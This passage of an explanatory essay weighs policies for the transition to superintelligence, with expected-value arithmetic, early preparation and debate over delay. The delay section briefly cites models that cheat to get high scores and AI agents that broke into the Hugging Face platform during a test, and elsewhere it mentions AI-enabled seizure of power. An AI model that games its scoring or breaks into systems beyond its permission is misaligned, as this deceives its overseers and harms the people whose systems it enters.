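If the chance of a soft takeoff is 40% and that of a hard takeoff is 10%, with 50% for the remaining outcome, the fast policy has an expected value of 5 + 40 − 10 = 35 and the checked policy has 4 + 28 − 2 = 30. A government that maximises expected value will choose the fast policy. If the chance of a soft takeoff is instead 30% and that of a hard one 20%, the values are 15 and 21, and the government will choose the checked policy. The choice changes when the chance of a hard takeoff reaches about 14.5%, so advisers who disagree over whether it is 10% or 20% will recommend opposite policies.

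The government can avoid that dispute by using a worst-case rule and choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the checked policy, whose worst result is −20, compared with −100 for the fast policy. But the government would have to make the same choice even if the chance of a hard takeoff were one in a billion. The choice also depends on which futures it considers. If it added a pandemic that only a superintelligence could stop in time, scored at −10 under the fast policy and −150 under the checked one, the rule would favour the fast policy, because its worst result would still be −100.

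The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it needs every value in the table. If the strong claim were true, the rows for the soft and hard takeoffs would be blank, and neither method would work.

Keeping options open can also help. Under the first set of probabilities, a government that could learn which future was coming before it chose would get 10, 100 or −20, an average of 43. That is 8 more than the fast policy gives, so the government should be willing to give up as much as 8 to wait for the information. This assumes that the information arrives while there is still time to use it, which might not happen in a hard takeoff.

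### Preparing before the transition

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for acting early. They estimated that the computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of running a system of given ability was falling tenfold a year. Together, these would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year. Once AI systems do as much research as people, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate the problem by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times faster, with leaders still thinking at ordinary human speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

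MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for a superintelligence to solve, if it does what people want. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, may be wasted effort if AI will soon do it much faster. But a group could use AI to seize power before superintelligence exists, and then control the superintelligence once it is built. New treaties and institutions also take years to set up.

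*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) rejects a riskier kind of waiting, in which people make climate change worse now and hope that superintelligence will fix it. It finds too little reason to think that a machine able to solve major human problems is close. AI's mathematical results in 2026 weaken the case for doubting that such a machine is close, but fixing climate change also requires building power stations and getting governments to cooperate, which mathematical proofs cannot do.

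Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country values a share s of the world's resources at √s, so that each addition matters less than the one before. A guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Rivals should therefore agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to sign an agreement, and it may have little reason to keep one it signed earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these promises credible is very hard, but they hope AI could help to verify them.

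They also want countries to settle rules for asteroid mining and for the rights of digital beings before either becomes urgent. They note that the last significant agreement on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. The next one could last as long, so it is important to get it right, and a bad agreement based on wrong guesses could do harm for decades. One remedy they suggest is a rule that takes effect only after a defined event, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of the Earth's.

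MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that most of the important technologies may be ones nobody has imagined. They therefore favour measures that would help in many different futures:

- letting civil servants use the best AI models
- building AI tools that check facts and make forecasts
- spreading data centres and chip factories across democratic countries
- helping responsible people into positions of power.

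They say much of this preparation, like home insurance, costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. But moving chip factories is expensive, and people disagree about which leaders would act responsibly. Better forecasts would also help someone trying to become a dictator.

### The case for delay

According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano wants companies to slow down now by pausing progress in the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until they can secure and control the results. Waiting until a system is dangerous might be too late, because somebody could steal it while its makers hesitated. Reed quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who thinks agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough to slow development. Irving adds that the heads of the AI companies want to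 act only if others do too.

Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* objects that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from almost any technology. For example, video games might absorb people so completely that they stop having children, and universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have set humanity on a path to dwindling away. This is a good objection to delaying every technology with unforeseeable effects, but it is weaker against Christiano, who gives specific reasons, including models that cheat to get high scores and the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during an OpenAI test.

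Delay also has a downside, because people die while they wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) quotes Bostrom's reply to those who say that building it will kill everyone: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe. If someone expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 years if it goes well, developing it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death is below 96%.

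Whether to wait a year still depends on how much waiting would lower the risk of catastrophe. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk is 10%, someone alive today has a 90% chance of reaching the good outcome without a delay. With a year's delay, the average chance is 99.25% of the new chance of success. Waiting is therefore better if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Christiano and Bostrom could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about how much safety research a year would bring.

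The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's case for moving fast abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's calculation leaves out people not yet born, who would lose their whole lives in an extinction but little from a year's delay. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that it omits important factors and does not say which timing would be best overall.

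People who want a slower transition disagree about whether to speed up work on algorithms now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest doing so, so that fewer easy improvements remain when AI takes over the research, which would make the fastest period of progress less extreme. Christiano wants to pause this work. Who is right depends on how far AI systems could improve themselves through better software alone before a shortage of chips slowed them down.
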